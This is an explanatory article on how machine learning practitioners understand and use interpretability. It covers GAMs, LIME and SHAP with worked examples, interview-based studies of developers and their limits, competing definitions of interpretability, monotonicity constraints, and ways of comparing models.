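# How machine learning practitioners understand and practise interpretability during development

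## Interpretability methods and how developers' use of them is studied

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand why a machine learning model produces its outputs. A bank may need to know why its model turned down an applicant, and an engineer may need to know why a model that worked last month has started making mistakes. Computer scientists have proposed many methods for answering such questions, but those who publish a method seldom have to use it at work. In about 2019, researchers began to interview, observe and survey practitioners (people whose job is to build, test or maintain models) to learn what they do with these methods and what they take interpretability to be.

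### Models, features and the stages of development

A machine learning model is a procedure that turns inputs into an output. A loan model, for example, takes facts about an applicant and returns a probability of default. Input variables, such as income or age, are called features. In training, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers until the outputs fit a set of past examples, so nobody writes the model's rules by hand.

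Training is only one part of a machine learning project. A team first frames the problem by deciding what the model should predict and for whom. It then collects and cleans data and does feature engineering, which means choosing, combining or rescaling the input variables. After training the model, the team validates it by testing it on examples held back from training. The team then deploys the model for real use and monitors it for falling accuracy as the world comes to differ from the training data.

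Schemes for dividing development into stages differ. *Investigating Issues that Lead to Code Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2025) merges three phases of a nine-phase workflow into one, leaving seven. *Large Language Models in the Data Science Lifecycle* (2025) uses five stages and notes that no scheme is universally accepted, though all cover much the same activities. The order of the stages matters more than their names, because much of the argument about practice concerns whether developers think about interpretability before training or only afterwards. The early stages are also easy to overlook. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research in which tools for responsible AI concentrated on technical stages such as statistical modelling and neglected the question of what value the system should bring.

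### Black-box models, readable models and explanations after the fact

Inherently interpretable models, which some authors call white-box or glass-box models, are simple enough for a person to follow. For example, a small decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, and a linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The workings of a black-box model are hidden or too complex for a person to trace. Neural networks are black-box models, and so are random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees.

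A model's interpretability depends on its size as well as its type. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, an interview study of industry practitioners, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) observe that a decision tree with enough branches or a linear model with enough variables is hard to understand, even if its structure is transparent. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) define an interpretable model as one that has explicit decision logic and is small enough for humans to handle. They add that many modern models, including large language models, have no known interpretable version.

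For a black-box model, developers use post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains the model's behaviour after training. Some of these methods work on only one type of model. Others are model-agnostic, meaning they only require access to the model's inputs and outputs. Many post-hoc methods produce a feature attribution, which scores each feature by its share in a prediction.

Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes how the model behaves overall, and a local explanation covers a single prediction. The two can disagree without either being wrong. For example, late payments might be the most important feature across all applicants but play no part in the refusal of an applicant who has never paid late.

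### How GAMs, LIME and SHAP work

A generalized additive model (GAM) is an inherently interpretable model that gives every feature its own curve and adds up the curves:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here E[y] is the expected output, β₀ is a constant, and f₁(x₁) is the height of the first feature's curve at this person's value. The function g links the sum to the kind of output the developer wants, such as a probability. If x₁ is age, a plot of f₁ shows the whole effect of age on the sum. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) describes a widely used Microsoft implementation, the Explainable Boosting Machine. It fits the curves in very small steps, cycling through the features so that their order does not matter. It can also add terms for pairs of features, which a developer can plot too.

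Models can be readable without losing much accuracy. Nori and colleagues compared their GAM with black-box models on five datasets, using a measure on which 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. In predicting which telephone customers would leave, the GAM scored 0.851, against 0.850 for XGBoost, a popular black-box method, and 0.824 for a random forest. On credit card fraud, the GAM scored 0.975 and XGBoost 0.981. Nori and colleagues were testing their own tool, however, and they ran every model on default settings and used tabular data rather than images or text.

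Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a post-hoc method, in *Why Should I Trust You?* Even if a model is too complicated to describe as a whole, a simple model may approximate it well enough near a single case. To explain a prediction about a document, LIME makes many altered copies by deleting words at random, runs the black-box model on each copy, and gives more weight to the copies closest to the original. It then fits a linear model to the weighted results, using only a few words, and the weights this model gives those words are the explanation. LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L measures how poorly g approximates the black box f near the case x, πₓ defines "near", and Ω penalises complexity.

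Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy on held-back examples. LIME showed that one prediction rested on words unrelated to religion, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", a problem the accuracy figure alone would have hidden. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

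The method's weak point is that it samples randomly, so a second run draws different copies. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this noise because distant copies carry little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), however, treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), another post-hoc method. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a joint payoff among players, and treats the features as the players and the prediction as the payoff. The calculation starts from a base value, which is the model's average prediction when none of the applicant's features are known. It then adds the features one at a time and records how much each one changes the prediction. Because the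 change can depend on which features have already been added, SHAP averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

For example, a hypothetical loan model might predict a default risk of 0.30 with no features known, 0.50 with only income known, 0.40 with only debt known and 0.70 with both known.

| Order | Change from income | Change from debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then debt | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 |
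| Debt first, then income | 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Income gets 0.25 and debt gets 0.15, which add up to the full rise of 0.40 from the base value to the prediction. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that only one way of scoring features has this property and two others: a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. This proof is a large part of SHAP's appeal. Developers can also add up scores over many predictions to get a global picture of the model.

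The proof leaves some practical choices open. Ten features can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so software has to approximate Shapley values. Most models also cannot run with an input missing, so the software needs a way to represent a feature that is "not known". *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) examines the usual method, which is to replace the missing input with values from other records. If features depend on one another, this creates combinations that could never occur, and the explanation then reflects the model's behaviour on inputs unlike anything in its training data.

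The other way of filling the gap preserves the relations between features, but Kumar and colleagues show that adding a duplicate feature can change its scores. Suppose the loan data record debt twice, in two identical columns. Averaging over what are now six orders gives income about 0.27 and each debt column about 0.07. The predictions are the same as before, but the redundant column has lowered debt's total from 0.15 to about 0.13. A developer who reads the scores as facts about the applicant, or about what causes default, is concluding more than the calculation supports.

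Feature attribution remains in common use. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 people who had worked with post-hoc explanations, and 70.6 per cent had used feature attribution, across 16 techniques. Only 17.6 per cent of the respondents worked in industry, so the survey is weak evidence about practice there. Research has partly moved away from feature attribution. When the same team had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from leading machine learning conferences, only 18 per cent were mainly about feature attribution, while 31 per cent concerned the concepts that a model represents internally.

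### Interviews, observation and surveys

Most of what researchers know about developers' practice comes from semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer brings a list of topics but lets the order and the follow-up questions depend on the answers. Moser and Korstjens (2017) put the usual length at 30 to 90 minutes in *Practical guidance to qualitative research*, a guide for health researchers.

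Hong and colleagues, for example, recorded interviews with 22 practitioners from 20 companies, averaging 52 minutes each. They used slides to guide each conversation through the person's role, the organization's projects, experiences with interpretability, and difficulties people met. Some researchers control the wording more tightly. In the interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), the interviewers asked everyone the same questions and asked each participant to distinguish "explainability" from "interpretability".

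Researchers use thematic coding to turn transcripts into findings. They attach short labels, or codes, to passages, then group the codes into broader themes. In Hong and colleagues' study, two authors first coded a subset of the interviews separately and compared the results. They agreed on a few central concepts, such as roles and goals, and coded the rest with those in mind, while the third author made an independent pass. Comparing codes guards against relying on one person's reading, but the themes are still a matter of interpretation, and a different team might have found different ones in the same transcripts.

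Researchers commonly stop interviewing at saturation, when further interviews add nothing new. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* describes an analysis of 60 interviews in which themes reached saturation by the twelfth, but the interviewees were fairly similar and the questions were narrow. Themes that cut across several sites and cultures took 20 to 40 interviews. *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* finds no definitive rule and suggests that loosely structured interviews may need larger samples.

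Recent studies remain small. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) is based on 20 interviews from April to November 2025, and *ExCritique* (2026) on nine, three of them with people who had never had to judge the quality of explanations directly. Hong and colleagues' 22 interviews are probably enough to identify themes that recur across industries, but they are too few to describe any one industry. Only one interviewee, for instance, represents manufacturing.

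In standard contextual inquiry, a researcher watches people do their own tasks at their workplace and asks about what they are doing. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, adapted this method for 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Each received a prepared notebook, an interactive document of code and charts, with a dataset, a trained model and either a GAM tool or SHAP. The researchers had planted faults in the data that resembled problems six of the participants' colleagues had described in earlier interviews. Since everyone faced the same faults, the researchers could count how many participants noticed them. But because the researchers supplied the tool, the study cannot show whether participants would have opened one on an ordinary working day.

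Kaur and colleagues then ran a survey to test their observations on more people. They received 253 responses and kept 197 after discarding gibberish and copied answers. They randomly assigned the tool each respondent saw, so differences between the groups can be attributed to the tool. The sample itself was not random, because they sent invitations through one company's mailing lists and social media, and a survey on interpretability is likely to attract people who already care about it.

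### What a study of 10 to 30 people can show

Small interview studies are useful for identifying what kinds of practice exist. One detailed account of a team that chooses features with a doctor is enough to show that this practice exists, how the team does it and what it hopes to gain. Interviews also capture practitioners' reasons and vocabulary, which log files and questionnaires tend to miss.

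Interview studies cannot show how common a practice is. Moser and Korstjens state that qualitative researchers choose participants for what they can contribute to understanding, and only secondarily for representativeness. Even if 22 people were drawn at random from the profession and 11 of them reported a practice, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 30 and 70 per cent. No margin of error applies to a sample of contacts. Counts of mentions are also misleading because participants in a free-flowing conversation are not all asked the same questions, and someone who never mentions a practice may still follow it.

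Interviews also cannot establish whether people do what they say. Moser and Korstjens warn that interviewees may give socially desirable answers, and most professionals would probably be reluctant to tell a researcher that they never check how their models work. Hong and colleagues considered observing people at work but chose interviews to reach more industries, and they recommend observation to corroborate their results.

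Recruitment may also have biased the findings. Hong and colleagues began with acquaintances in industry (convenience sampling) and asked them to suggest people at other companies (snowball sampling). They invited people who had dealt with interpretability problems or who needed to communicate model results to others. This was a sensible way to find informative interviewees, but developers who ship black-box models without thinking about interpretability were unlikely to be invited. The interviews therefore probably overstate how much attention the profession pays to interpretability.

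Hong and colleagues concluded that interpretability is largely a matter of communication and trust between colleagues. They had chosen interviewees partly because those people had to explain models to others, which may have influenced this conclusion. The interviewees' accounts are detailed enough that the role of communication and trust is hard to doubt, but it is much less certain how central that role is for developers who weren't interviewed.

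The make-up of the group has a similar effect. Five of the 22 worked in banking or finance and three in healthcare, where there is pressure to explain a refused loan or a wrong prognosis, and at least two built interpretability tools for a living. Seventeen described themselves as data scientists or machine learning engineers, so much of what the study reports about auditors, managers and end users is the developers' view of them. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not hear directly from every role they describe.

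## What practitioners mean by interpretability

Researchers usually define interpretability either as a property of a model, like its size or accuracy, or as a match between the model and somebody's mental model, which is that person's picture of how the system works and what it will do. Practitioners use both ideas, but when they talk about their own work, they tend to start with a particular person who needs to know something for a particular reason.

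### Definitions in research

The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes interpretability as a property of the model. It defines an interpretable model as one that makes predictions in an obvious way that a person can understand from its internal structure. Its example is a sparse decision tree, which has few branches. A developer can apply this definition without knowing who will read the tree, but what counts as obvious depends on the reader, and the definition doesn't describe one.

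Definitions based on mental models explicitly include the person trying to understand the model. One version is simulatability, which *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* (2025) describes as how easily a person can predict a model's output for new inputs after seeing earlier outputs. Researchers can measure this by asking people to make these predictions.

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, give a formal version. Let m be the model, h the user's own reasoning, and τ a translation from the model's codes into the user's words. The model is interpretable to that user if, for every input x,

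τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

For example, suppose a loan model receives a row of numbers. One way to assess the risk is to run the model and translate its output into words, such as "high risk". Another is to translate the row into words, such as "low income, large debts", and let the user judge the risk. The model is fully interpretable to this user if both methods always give the same answer, and partly interpretable if they agree only for some inputs.

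Most models have too many possible inputs for anyone to check this equation on each one. Even an image of 100 black-or-white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Barbiero and colleagues therefore propose checking a much smaller set of concepts that carry all the information relevant to the prediction.

The equation can also express two kinds of match, because h could be the user's view of the right answer or the user's forecast of the model's output. A loan officer who can simulate the model might know that it will refuse an applicant and still think the refusal is wrong.

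No definition of interpretability is generally accepted. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that only 11 per cent of the explainability papers they analysed formally defined their explanatory goals. The survey *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) groups published definitions by where and why people need an explanation, who receives it, what it contains and how it reaches them. It finds that existing definitions still refer to a generic "user" or "human", which hides differences in what people need and can understand.

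### How practitioners define the terms

Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, asked 14 practitioners to define "explainability", the word used throughout their study. The practitioners came from 11 companies (nine German, one Swiss and one Nigerian), and all had at least two years' experience of AI projects. The researchers sorted the answers into four groups, and the table gives one example from each.

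| Group | Example of a definition | Who gave it | Intended audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency and trust | Turning a black box into a white box, so that practitioners can understand it | AI solution architect, face recognition | Engineers and other technical staff |
| User understanding and decisions | Explaining decisions to business teams and regulators | Data scientist and architect, e-commerce | End users |
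| Model insight and improvement | Using explainability as a debugging tool to improve performance | Data scientist, audio data | Engineers and other technical staff |
| Safety and bias | Describing what happens inside a black box and avoiding bias against people | Chief architect, autonomous driving | Engineers and other technical staff |

Habiba and colleagues' full table lists five people under transparency and trust, six under user understanding, three under model insight and two under safety and bias. Two people appear twice. In the article's text, a few people are in different groups and only one is under safety and bias, so the boundaries between the groups are loose.

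Job role seems to have influenced the answers. The eight data scientists generally focused on transparency and on whether people would accept the system. An AI safety expert wanted developers to address explainability at every stage, from requirements to testing. A person responsible for AI ethics described explainability as extra output that points users to the important parts of the input, and a data manager emphasised the need to explain the data behind the model.

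However, apart from the data scientists and two solution architects, each job had only one representative, so the effect of the job cannot be separated from that of the person or the product. The two solution architects worked for the same company, but one defined explainability by understanding a model's limits and the other by safety and bias. One worked on face recognition and the other on autonomous driving, which may explain the difference.

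The intended audience also varied within the groups. Of the 16 entries in the table, seven were meant for end users and nine for engineers or other technical staff. The group concerned with user understanding was evenly split, with three entries for each audience. In that group, a data engineer working on insurance systems wanted to decode predictions in a user-friendly way for technical colleagues. The "user" in a heading such as "user understanding" can therefore mean either an end user or a member of technical staff.

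Habiba and colleagues compared these answers with five definitions from the research literature, one of which is "explicitly explaining decisions to people". They found the published definitions generic and the practitioners' more specific, and concluded that a definition should take account of the stakeholders and the system's domain. This contrast is partly a result of the method, because the interviewers encouraged people to define explainability in the context of the systems they were working on, so their answers would naturally mention a system and its users.

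Practitioners can sound much more like the research literature when an interviewer asks them what the terms mean. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, ten of 15 interviewees took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, regardless of any specific output. Ten also took explainability to mean explaining an output, regardless of what happens inside the model. Seven said the two terms were interchangeable. Interviewees from industry used simpler and more consistent terms than academic researchers, so the confusion doesn't come only from practitioners who haven't read the literature.

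In *What Do People Really Want When They Say They Want "Explainable AI?"*, Brennen (2020) had found similar confusion among people in government and industry. After 40 interviews and two focus groups over nine months, Brennen concluded that inconsistent terminology was hindering discussion. People also wanted explainable AI for different purposes, including debugging models, understanding bias and building trust. Each purpose involves a different user and probably needs a different kind of explanation. The tools of the time served some purposes better than others.

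Differences in purpose matter more than differences in vocabulary, which an agreed glossary would resolve. A developer who wants to find a bug and an official who wants to detect bias could agree on every definition and still need different things from the same model. Purposes were still diverse in the more recent survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, which let respondents choose more than one. Of those surveyed, 58.8 per cent wanted to understand patterns in data and 52.9 per cent wanted to debug models, while only 8.8 per cent mentioned complying with regulations.

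### Builders, breakers and consumers

Hong and colleagues organized this variety by asking who takes part in interpretability work. From their interviews, they drew three roles:

- Model builders design, develop and test models and connect them to an organization's data systems. Most are data scientists or data engineers.
- Model breakers know enough about the domain, the business or the law to tell when a model is going wrong, though they may not be experts in machine learning. They include doctors who advise on a medical model, product managers and auditors.
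- Model consumers use the model's outputs. Examples are a bank representative explaining a loan decision and an engineer deciding whether a machine is about to fail. They often work for the same company as the builders.

These roles describe what people do with a model, so one person can hold several at once. For example, a data scientist at a social media company built a model to predict which users would return to the service, mainly to learn which factors were associated with returning, with accuracy a secondary aim. The data scientist was both the builder of the model and a consumer of what it revealed. Another participant, a medical doctor who built hospital models, could also recognize, as a breaker would, which errors would be catastrophic for a patient.

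Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* that a role label mixes up what people know with what they need. Builders usually know the most about machine learning, but an auditor with less expertise may also want to examine individual cases and features. Doctors and patients can both be consumers of a diagnostic model, but they differ greatly in medical knowledge, and the doctor has to choose which treatment to recommend while the patient has to decide whether to accept it. Role labels also don't reflect how a person's needs change as they become familiar with the model.

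Suresh and colleagues propose describing people's knowledge separately from their needs. Knowledge can be formal (theory from a textbook), instrumental (skill with tools) or personal (lived experience). It can concern machine learning, the subject of the data or the wider social setting. Needs are divided into goals, objectives and tasks. Two long-term goals, understanding and trust, underlie seven shorter-term objectives, such as debugging a model, complying with regulations or contesting a decision. People pursue these objectives through specific tasks, and one task can serve several of them. For example, detecting discrimination helps an applicant contest a refusal and also helps a company decide how far to act on the model's output.

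The objection is sound, and Hong and colleagues' point that one person can hold several roles doesn't resolve it, because the doctor and the patient are two people who share one role. But Suresh and colleagues derived their scheme from published work, including 58 papers that they coded to test it, whereas the three roles come from practitioners' accounts of their work. The roles are useful for describing who works with whom, but the finer scheme is better for deciding what to show each person.

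### Interpretability as a comparison of mental models

Hong and colleagues also argue that interpretability is a continuing process in which several people compare their mental models and negotiate over what the machine learning model should do and what they need to know about it. They do not see it as a fixed property of a model or as a match between the model and one user.

When a model's output surprises a doctor or a client, the builder has to judge whether the person or the model is wrong, using a third mental model, the builder's own. One participant, the chief technology officer of a software company, expected human experts to make frequent but small errors. A demand-forecasting model, by contrast, isn't constrained to plausible levels of demand and can be wrong by orders of magnitude. Someone with this belief would suspect the model first if the expert's and the model's answers were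 very far apart.

Some participants organized their work to make the comparison possible. The doctor who built hospital models said that in his organization a person always read the case before the computer gave a recommendation. This order keeps the recommendation from biasing the person and leaves two independent answers to compare. A user-experience researcher tried to bring his team closer to the people a model would affect, so the team could ask them what they needed instead of guessing.

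The comparison between models and users' understanding continues because both change. Builders retrain and replace models, monitoring after deployment reopens questions that seemed settled, and users learn. Many of Hong and colleagues' participants seemed to treat interpretability as a goal to organize work around, without expecting to achieve it once and for all.

These accounts are good evidence that interpretability work is social and never quite finished, but weaker evidence about what interpretability itself is. Mechanics inspect a car every year and may disagree about its brakes, but the condition of the brakes is still a property of the car. To show that interpretability is different, Hong and colleagues would need a case in which it changes while the model stays the same.

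### A model in which higher grades never hurt

The most precise example in the interviews came from the head of machine learning at an internet company, who oversaw more than 50 models. She had realized that many of people's expectations about a model concern the shape of the relationship between input and output, such as that the output should not go down as an input goes up. Her team could build such an expectation into a model as a shape constraint, a rule about how the output may change with a feature. For example, she could guarantee to users that neither a student's grade point average nor their score on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, was ever "hurting".

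This type of rule is a monotonicity constraint. Write g for the grade average, t for the test score and z for all the other features. The model f satisfies the constraint for grades if

f(g₂, t, z) ≥ f(g₁, t, z) whenever g₂ ≥ g₁

and a matching rule applies to the test score. If the training method enforces the rule exactly, it holds for every possible applicant, including people unlike anyone in the training data. Users can rely on it without knowing how the model works inside. A list of feature attributions offers no such assurance, because it describes predictions the model has already made.

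The guarantee still leaves much unexplained. The table shows two hypothetical models that satisfy it. The three applicants differ only in their grades and test scores, and a higher prediction is better for the applicant.

| Applicant | Grade average | Test score | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.2 | 160 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B | 3.6 | 160 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| C | 3.6 | 155 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

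Applicant B has the same test score as A but better grades, and the same grades as C but a better test score. Neither model gives B a lower prediction than A or C. B's better grades add 0.15 to the prediction in Model 1 and nothing in Model 2, so the constraint ensures that better grades never lower a prediction, but not that they raise it. The constraint doesn't determine how A and C rank, because A has the better test score and C has the better grades. Model 1 ranks C above A, and Model 2 does the reverse.

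The guarantee also does not show why applicant A received 0.40, what the other features contributed or whether 0.40 is accurate. It applies only if all the other features stay the same. If course difficulty is one of them, a student who raised their average by choosing easier courses could receive a lower prediction, even though the constraint holds.

Users of the constrained model therefore get a reliable answer to one question that mattered to them, which is much less than understanding the model. The participant seems to have seen her task this way too, as she described interpretability as "finding the guarantees that different groups of users need".

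### When the colleague's expectation is wrong

The grade constraint works well because the expectation behind it is reasonable. Another participant, the chief executive of a consulting firm, used "superstition" to mean a client's belief that something was always true and important. He found that most such beliefs were correct but some were folk wisdom.

A model does not necessarily improve when it matches someone's mental model more closely. Suppose a manager at a lender is sure that a longer time at the same address never raises an applicant's risk. A builder could impose this belief as a constraint, which would bring the model closer to the manager's mental model. But if the manager is mistaken, the constraint prevents the model from using a real pattern, and its predictions get worse.

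The head of machine learning treated a large loss of accuracy as a sign that the expectation behind a constraint might be wrong. She also said that she lacked good tools to find out why a model was not monotonic when she thought it should be. A loss of accuracy is not enough to show that the expectation is wrong, because the problem may be in the data. For example, a law school might train a model to predict success using only the students it admitted. Those with low grades may have been admitted for exceptional strengths that are not recorded in the data, and may have done well. An unconstrained model could then learn that low grades predict success. The constraint would reduce accuracy on held-out data from the same school, even though the common-sense expectation was right for applicants in general.

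In both cases, it matters whether a match means that the person agrees with the model or can predict what it will do. A builder can show the manager the pattern for long-standing residents without persuading him that it is real. The manager can then predict what the model will do, and either look for an error in the data or change his mind. If interpretability meant agreement, the model would count as less interpretable than the constrained version, even though the manager now understands it better.

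Hong and colleagues' idea of comparison handles this situation well because it leaves open which side should change. It also gives the builder considerable power, since the builder usually decides whether a mismatch is a superstition or a bug, even though their own mental model may be the mistaken one. Hong and colleagues heard mostly from data scientists, who were more likely to describe a client's superstitions than their own.

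### One model, two readers

Suppose, for example, that a bank uses a GAM with 30 features to assess loans. Several features are rescaled combinations of others, and the curves add up to log-odds, a transformed version of a probability. An engineer can read every curve and predict what will happen if an applicant's debts fall, but a compliance officer cannot tell what most of the curves mean. If the officer then takes a statistics course, the plots become readable, even though the model hasn't changed.

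The model is more accurately described as interpretable to the engineer from the start and to the officer only later. If interpretability were simply a property of the model, a single answer would have to hold for both readers, and it would ignore either the officer's difficulty or the engineer's success.

The two readers also have different purposes, since the engineer wants to find faults in the calculation and the officer wants to know whether the bank is treating people lawfully. The officer may know about redlining, the practice of refusing loans to whole districts, which disadvantaged minority residents. Suresh and colleagues give it as an example of social background that a purely technical explanation of a loan model omits. An engineer without this knowledge could follow every step from postcode to prediction and not see a problem. The model would be interpretable to that engineer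 for debugging but not for detecting discrimination.

Several recent works define interpretability relative to an audience. *GFGE* (2026) defines it by what an observer can understand and notes that two people may draw different meanings from the same display. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* reports Zhou and Danks's argument that interpretability exists only for a specific audience, such as engineers, users or people affected by a model, and that researchers should measure it against that audience's goals. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly concludes that the best explanation depends on the concepts its reader already has and on what the reader wants to do, such as make a crude change to the model or guarantee its performance.

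Someone who holds that interpretability is a property of the model could reasonably reply that researchers can specify a standard reader and then examine only the model. Chemists similarly treat solubility as a property of salt once they have specified the liquid, even though salt dissolves in water but not in oil. On this view, the statistics course changed the officer but not the model's interpretability.

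Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, show how to specify such a reader. Their "bounded formal user" has a fixed vocabulary of concepts, a way of judging how far each concept applies, and limited capacity for computation. A model is interpretable to this user if it meets three conditions:

1. The model uses each concept in the same sense as the user.
2. Once the values of the concepts are fixed, nothing else can change the output. If a model identifies an apple because it is small and round, changing the background of the picture must make no difference.
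3. The model combines concepts in ways the user can work through. A rule with a thousand conditions fails, however clear each condition is.

Developers can build these conditions into a model's structure. Once they know what the user means by each concept, they can check the model without asking anyone whether it feels understandable.

The reply also explains why people can sensibly compare models without mentioning an audience. Almost everyone will find a list of four rules easier to follow than a list of four thousand. The reply also guards against an abuse of audience-based definitions, since a vendor could call any model interpretable by naming a sufficiently expert reader. The 2025 definition by Barbiero and colleagues implies that every function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable user and translation. One of Hong and colleagues' participants, a head of machine learning,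 offered some support for the reply by pointing to facts about a model that don't depend on who is looking at it. The participant said that developers know what data a model has seen and which inputs it acts on, whereas nobody can be sure what a human decision-maker took into account.

But Barbiero and colleagues accept that a standard reader is still an audience, and note that different assumptions about the user lead to different theories of interpretability. If the bank takes its engineers as the standard, a regulator cannot tell from its claim to have an interpretable model whether the compliance officer can understand it. The word "interpretable" is good enough on its own for comparing two models that similar people will read. But anyone who claims that a model can be used needs to name the person and the purpose, for instance by saying that a compliance officer with no training in statistics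 can tell which features raise an applicant's risk. The bank could test that claim by asking some compliance officers to try.

The grade constraint fits this conclusion. It mathematically guarantees that higher grades never lower the model's prediction, whoever the reader is. This helped people understand the model because they wanted to know whether good grades could count against someone. It would do little to help a compliance officer who wanted to know whether the model treated men and women alike.

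## How developers use interpretability methods to check and compare models

After training a model, a team has to decide whether the model is good enough to use and, if not, what to change. Accuracy on held-back examples helps, but many of Hong and colleagues' participants said aggregate statistics were not enough. They typically combined checks of single cases, checks of features and side-by-side comparisons of whole models.

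### Single cases

A test case is an input for which the team knows in advance what the model should do. Builders usually choose test cases with model breakers, who know more about the subject. For example, a business analyst at a bank might insist that an applicant with a high income, no debts and a long record of repayment must be rated low risk. Builders also look for edge cases, where the model is especially uncertain or may behave unexpectedly, such as an applicant with no credit history.

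Testing a model on individual cases can reveal errors that barely affect its average accuracy. If a model wrongly refuses ten applicants without a credit history in a test set of 2,000 people, those errors lower its accuracy by only half a percentage point. However, test cases only cover situations that somebody thought of. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this limit but report that builders often test black-box models with such cases.

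When a model fails a test case, LIME and SHAP might help developers find out why. Many participants had tried such methods, but most were uneasy about them because the results were unstable and the methods themselves were opaque. A principal data scientist in banking found LIME "highly volatile". Its results changed with the features used and with the random seed, the number that determines which altered copies of the input the software draws. SHAP gave this participant consistent results, but they didn't think that was good enough because SHAP's values are also estimates. The caution is reasonable, since a method that repeats the same poor approximation will also give consistent results.

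Developers can also explain a single prediction by finding the training examples that most influenced it. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) describes an insurance organization that wanted to show customers which past drivers had most affected their premiums. The organization used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a prediction. The calculation was too slow for practical use, and many of the drivers it identified were outliers whose unusual records influenced everyone's predictions. Such a list is useless to customers, but it might help a developer find bad records in the training data.

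### Features

To examine a model's features, builders usually rank them by importance and judge whether the ranking is plausible. A ranking can show that a model relies on a feature it shouldn't, or doesn't use one it should. Builders often share rankings with colleagues, who may notice different problems. A senior data scientist in healthcare said that other people's perspectives had exposed features that were not properly coded and others that were "overwhelmingly biasing".

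Developers can learn more from lower-ranked features than from the top ones. The consulting executive who spoke of clients' superstitions said that the top features were usually "rather banal" and showed that the model had learned the obvious. Around the fifth or sixth feature, he began to find new things that the business might be able to influence. In a model that predicts which customers will leave a telephone company, for instance, contract length might rank first and recent calls to the helpline sixth. However, scores lower down a ranking are often close together, so a little noise can change their order. Developers who find an interesting feature in sixth place should run the method again to check that it stays there.

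Inspecting features can also expose a misleading correlation. Bhatt and colleagues describe an organization that analysed videos of drivers' faces. Its engineers trained one model to detect smiles and another, on the same images with different labels, to detect raised cheeks. They then used heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a prediction, and found that the cheek detector relied on the mouth. It did so because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile, so it would presumably have failed on somebody who raised their cheeks without smiling.

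The same engineers could review the heatmaps for one video but not for 100 million frames. Averaging the heatmaps was meaningless because a given pixel might show a mouth in one frame and a window in the next. Tabular data is easier to summarize because a column such as income means the same thing in every row.

Some data scientists hoped that explanations would help them simplify their models. One told Bhatt and colleagues that a model with 60 features might be just as effective with five, but didn't know how to divide importance between features that affect each other. In the earlier example of a loan dataset that records debt twice, each debt column gets a low score, so both look expendable. Removing one would lose no information, but removing both would lose all the information about debt. The scores measure how much the existing model relies on each feature, so the only sure way to find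 out whether a model can do without a feature is to train one without it.

### Whole models

Comparing models was one of the most frequent tasks that Hong and colleagues' participants described. Builders compare versions with different features, training data, algorithms or hyperparameters (settings the developer chooses before training). They also compare a proposed model with the one already in use, but participants had no established method or common set of tools for any of these comparisons. Hong and colleagues found that most interpretability tools offered little or no support for comparing models, and named only one notable exception, Manifold.

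To compare an old loan model with a new one, a lender might test both on the same 1,000 past applicants, with each model either accepting or refusing each person.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 840 | 60 |
| Old model wrong | 60 | 40 |

Both models are equally accurate, with 900 correct decisions each, but they disagree about 120 people. The new model corrects 60 of the old model's mistakes and makes 60 new ones. Before switching, the lender would want to know who the new mistakes affect and whether those people have something in common, such as a short credit history. Neither the accuracy figures nor a separate explanation of each model would show this directly.

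Comparing explanations of two models is harder still. If LIME ranks debt second for the old model and fourth for the new one, the models may differ, or LIME may have drawn different random copies. Running LIME several times on the old model would show how much the ranking varies by chance. SHAP scores depend partly on the records the software uses to fill in missing features, so the builder should use the same records for both models. The head of data science at a healthcare company told Hong and colleagues that the team generally kept its datasets the same when comparing models, which is sensible for this reason too.

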